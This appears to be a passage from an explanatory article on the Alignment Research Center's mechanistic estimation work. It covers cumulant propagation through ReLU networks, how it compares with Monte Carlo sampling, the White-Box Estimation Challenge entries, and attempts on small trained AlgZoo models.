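One of their examples is twin primes, pairs of primes $x$ and $x+2$. About one in $\ln N$ of the numbers up to $N$ is prime, so the default estimate, which treats the two as independent, is $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs. But if $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. All known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The default estimate is the same for pairs $x$ and $x+1$, but it is badly wrong because one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Calculating the random variation would not have revealed that mistake.

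An estimate of a sum of products is especially sensitive to a missed relationship when the products have opposite signs. In the hypothetical example below, each of three attention heads contributes its attention weight times the amount it would add to the margin at full attention.

| Head | Average weight | Average amount | Product of averages | Covariance | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
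| A | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | −6 | −3 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| Sum | | | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

If a forecaster notices only head C's covariance, their estimate of that head's contribution changes by 20%, but their estimate of the total drops by 60%, from 1 to 0.4. The original estimate of 1 was closer to the truth because the two covariances it left out nearly cancelled. Christiano and colleagues accept that a valid argument can make an estimate worse in this way, and they don't expect any method of revising estimates to avoid it.

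### Cumulants

Cumulants organise these corrections by the number of quantities involved. The first-order cumulant $\kappa(X)$ is the mean. The second-order cumulant $\kappa(X,Y)$ is the covariance, or the variance if $X$ and $Y$ are the same. Higher orders follow from a rule that the average of a product equals a sum over all the ways to split its factors into groups. For three factors,

$$E[XYZ]=\kappa(X)\kappa(Y)\kappa(Z)+\kappa(X)\kappa(Y,Z)+\kappa(Y)\kappa(X,Z)+\kappa(Z)\kappa(X,Y)+\kappa(X,Y,Z).$$

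If the three are independent, only the first term remains. The last term is the part that the means and covariances don't account for. It is zero for jointly normal variables, as are all cumulants above the second order, so the higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in the same paper, carries estimates of the low-order cumulants through a network one layer at a time. For example, suppose a network has two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes $z_1=x_1$ and $z_2=0.6x_1+0.8x_2$, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero to give $a_1$ and $a_2$. The second layer computes $u=a_1-a_2$, and a second ReLU gives the output.

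1. **First linear layer.** Means and covariances pass through a matrix $W$ exactly: the new means are $W\mu$ and the new covariances $W\Sigma W^\top$. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
2. **First ReLU.** For normal inputs with these means and variances, each output has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}=0.399$ and variance 0.341. A covariance of $r$ becomes
$$\frac{r}{4}+\frac{r^2}{4\pi}+\frac{r^4}{48\pi}+\dots,$$
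which is 0.180 for $r=0.6$.
3. **Second linear layer.** The mean of $u$ is 0 and its variance is $0.341+0.341-2\times0.180=0.322$.
4. **Second ReLU.** If $u$ were normal, the average output would be 0.399 times its standard deviation, or 0.227.

But $u$ is not normal. It is exactly zero on 35% of inputs, when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both negative. The exact average output is 0.178, and the estimate approaches it as the forecaster keeps more information:

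| Information about $a_1$ and $a_2$ | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances, presuming independence | 0.329 |
| Covariance as well | 0.227 |
| Third and fourth cumulants as well | 0.206 |
| Exact answer | 0.178 |

### Why width helps

The method discards all cumulants above some order $K$, apart from a few special cases. In a wide layer, each value is a sum of many weakly related terms, so its distribution tends to be close to normal. If $u$ were the scaled sum of 128 independent pairs like the one above, the error of the normal approximation would fall from 27% to about 0.07%.

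Neurons in one layer share their inputs, so they aren't independent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that the covariance between two different neurons in a wide random network is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width, so the later terms of the covariance series are small too. Keeping only the first term, $r/4$, underestimates the covariance by 16% for $r=0.6$, but by only 2% for $r=0.06$, the typical size at a width of 256.

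A neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so the same shortcut would always make the variances 27% too low. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate, more accurate method to calculate variances and higher cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. For odd $K$, they also track one number that summarises the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

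### Accuracy on wide random networks

The networks in this study are stacks of linear layers and ReLUs, with no attention and no residual stream. The weights are independent normal variables with variance $2/n$, and the inputs are standard normal. For each draw of the weights, the task is to estimate that network's average output over all inputs.

The baseline is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. Reaching a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. Each run takes about $n^2$ operations for a fixed number of layers, so the total number of operations grows like $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their basic method reaches the same accuracy with a number of operations that grows no faster. A second version stores the higher cumulants in a compressed form and needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$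 operations, provided $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$. The proofs assume polynomial activation functions and a fixed depth, though the researchers expect them to extend to ReLU.

The experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the advantage depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Cumulant propagation compared with sampling for equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
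| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once it tracks cumulants up to the fourth order |

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, was at most about 10 times better than simple sampling. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The new method often does worse when compared by running time, because the researchers did little to optimise the code.

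The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With the same computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer than that, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%, while sampling would have an error of about 1,000%. Cumulant propagation remained better than all the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

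Wrongly presuming independence also causes the largest errors when the event is rare. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, far too small to estimate by sampling. But if they share a single cause, the probability could be as high as $10^{-6}$, and an estimate that presumed independence would then be too low by a factor of a trillion.

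### The matching sampling principle

ARC hopes that results like these hold far more generally. Its matching sampling principle, as stated in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026), is that for every computation that starts from a random input, there is a "mechanistic" estimator of the average output whose performance is "at least as good as that of random sampling". A mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the structure of the computation, whereas sampling generalises from examples. For a trained network, the estimator may also receive advice about that structure.

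Wu and colleagues' intuition is that checking cases blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. They acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

Other random problems provide supporting evidence. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, developed competitive methods for problems such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas, but none of these problems involves learned parameters. The principle is also hard to test directly because "mechanistic" has no formal definition.

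ARC tried to avoid this problem with a stronger conjecture that needs no such definition. The squared error of sampling falls like $1/N$ after $N$ runs, and the sum of $1/N$ over all $N$ is infinite. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors have a finite sum. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, and Hilton and colleagues checked it by computer in December 2026. They conclude that the main conjecture is very likely false. The counterexample doesn't apply to the matching sampling principle itself, and they consider it only a small piece of evidence against that principle.

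### A contest at greater depth

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's relative squared error grows with depth like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. If they are right, going from 4 layers to 32 at a width of $n = 256$, with cumulants up to the third order ($K = 3$), would increase the error by a factor of about 500.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the center's methods "break down as the depth grows" and invites others to improve them. Contestants could use any approach, including sampling. In Phase 1, the networks were 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and the computing budget was enough for about 65,000 runs of each network. The score, where lower was better, was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, which was counted as at least 10%.

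*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes a contest entry that used a form of cumulant propagation with extra corrections learned from 499,000 random networks, and that scored worse than sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) instead runs the network on a fixed set of inputs chosen to cover all directions evenly. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveys the other contestants' reports, including two entries from Team Puffi. The table gives errors and scores in units of $10^{-7}$.

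| Entry | Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper | Cumulants with learned corrections | 150 | 19.5 |
| Team Puffi, first entry | Cumulants with a compressed fourth order | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Reference | Simple Monte Carlo sampling | | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread inputs | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Evenly spread inputs with a cumulant correction | 1.9 | 0.9 |

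Pepper's experiments help explain the loss. Tracking all the third-order cumulants would have used 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget. In the deep layers, a substitute that needed less computation captured only about half of the variation in the quantities it was meant to track, compared with 93% for the full version. When Pepper inserted the true means and covariances at every layer, the error fell to 8.1, which is 4.7 times better than quasi-Monte Carlo with the same amount of arithmetic. So the formulas for passing through a single ReLU work well enough, and the problem is that each layer starts from slightly wrong cumulants and passes its own errors on to the next.

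Combining the two approaches can also improve the estimate. Team Puffi's second entry used cumulants to estimate averages in the ninth layer, where such estimates are still fairly accurate, and compared them with the averages from its own runs. It then used the difference to correct the final result, which reduced the squared error by 17.6%.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) confirms that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, made the networks in Phase 2 wider (1,024) and shallower (16 layers) to give cumulant methods a better chance. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, but no public results seem to show yet whether the change was enough.

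### When different inputs give independent outputs

A theorem about random networks suggests another reason why sampling was hard to beat. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, fix two different inputs and ask how strongly the outputs are correlated over random draws of the weights. They show that for wide, deep networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and has zero mean under a standard normal distribution:

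$$E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}[\sigma(z)]=0.$$

The proof follows the correlation from layer to layer. If it is $k$ in one layer, it is

$$\mathcal C(k)=\frac{b_0+b_1k+b_2k^2+\dots}{b_0+b_1+b_2+\dots}$$

in the next, where no $b_m$ is negative and $b_0$ is the square of the activation function's mean. If the mean is zero, a correlation of 0 stays at 0, and repeated layers pull other correlations towards it. Otherwise each layer adds some correlation even between unrelated inputs. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its mean is positive (0.399). Subtracting 0.399 from its output satisfies the condition, and the tanh function satisfies it without any change.

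| Activation function | Starting correlation | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus 0.399 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With ReLU, the correlation approaches 1 with depth. By this formula, even two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.97 after 32 layers. The output of such a network depends mostly on its weights and only slightly on the input, so a few runs give a good estimate of the average. This probably helped the sampling methods in the contest.

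The theorem doesn't justify presuming that the neurons of a given network are independent, because it concerns the same output on different inputs and averages over the weights. It also applies only to very wide networks, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson propose the zero-mean networks as a test case for another ARC conjecture, which holds that when a random computation has an extremely unlikely property, there is a short explanation for it.

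### Why training is the hard case

All the estimates so far rely on random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each step of training as the much harder inductive step.

A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million sets of three different neurons, each with its own third-order cumulant. In a random network, these cumulants are not systematically aligned with the next layer's weights, so their effects mostly cancel. Training can make many of these small effects point the same way. For example, Ahn and Yu found matched readers and writers in trained MLPs, which means the weights are no longer independent.

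Training could also make one high-order cumulant matter a great deal. In the earlier example of three random signs, the products $\xi_1\xi_2$, $\xi_1\xi_3$ and $\xi_2\xi_3$ are uncorrelated, so an estimate that uses only means and covariances predicts that the three multiplied together will average 0, but the result is always 1. Any method that stops at the second order would fail on a network that had learned to compute something similar. Tracking every higher order is impractical, because at a width of 256 the fourth-order cumulant alone has more than four billion entries before allowing for symmetry.

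ARC's proposed solution is to give the estimator advice about which higher-order terms to keep. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to monitor training, detect structure as it forms, and turn it into such advice. This is still mostly a plan, though Wu and colleagues did train a small network to imitate a random one by minimising a cumulant estimate of its error. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

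### Three small trained networks

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how quickly the problem becomes difficult. ARC describes three of the models in detail. Each reads a list of numbers one at a time and then gives the position of the second largest. ARC tried to estimate each model's accuracy from its weights.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
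|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

For the smallest model, the difference between its two output scores has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with different positive coefficients in different regions of the input space. In most regions, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees the right answer. In the other two regions, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the model can be wrong only when the two inputs are almost the same. A geometric calculation gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

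Checking regions one by one also worked for the 32-parameter model, after the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this method is not feasible for the largest model.

The researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable role in this model. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Others compute the maximum with a different number left out, which helps find the second largest. These roles cover only 5 of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections to the rest. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and the researchers have no estimate of how the errors add up. The Alignment Research Center says that matching sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough.
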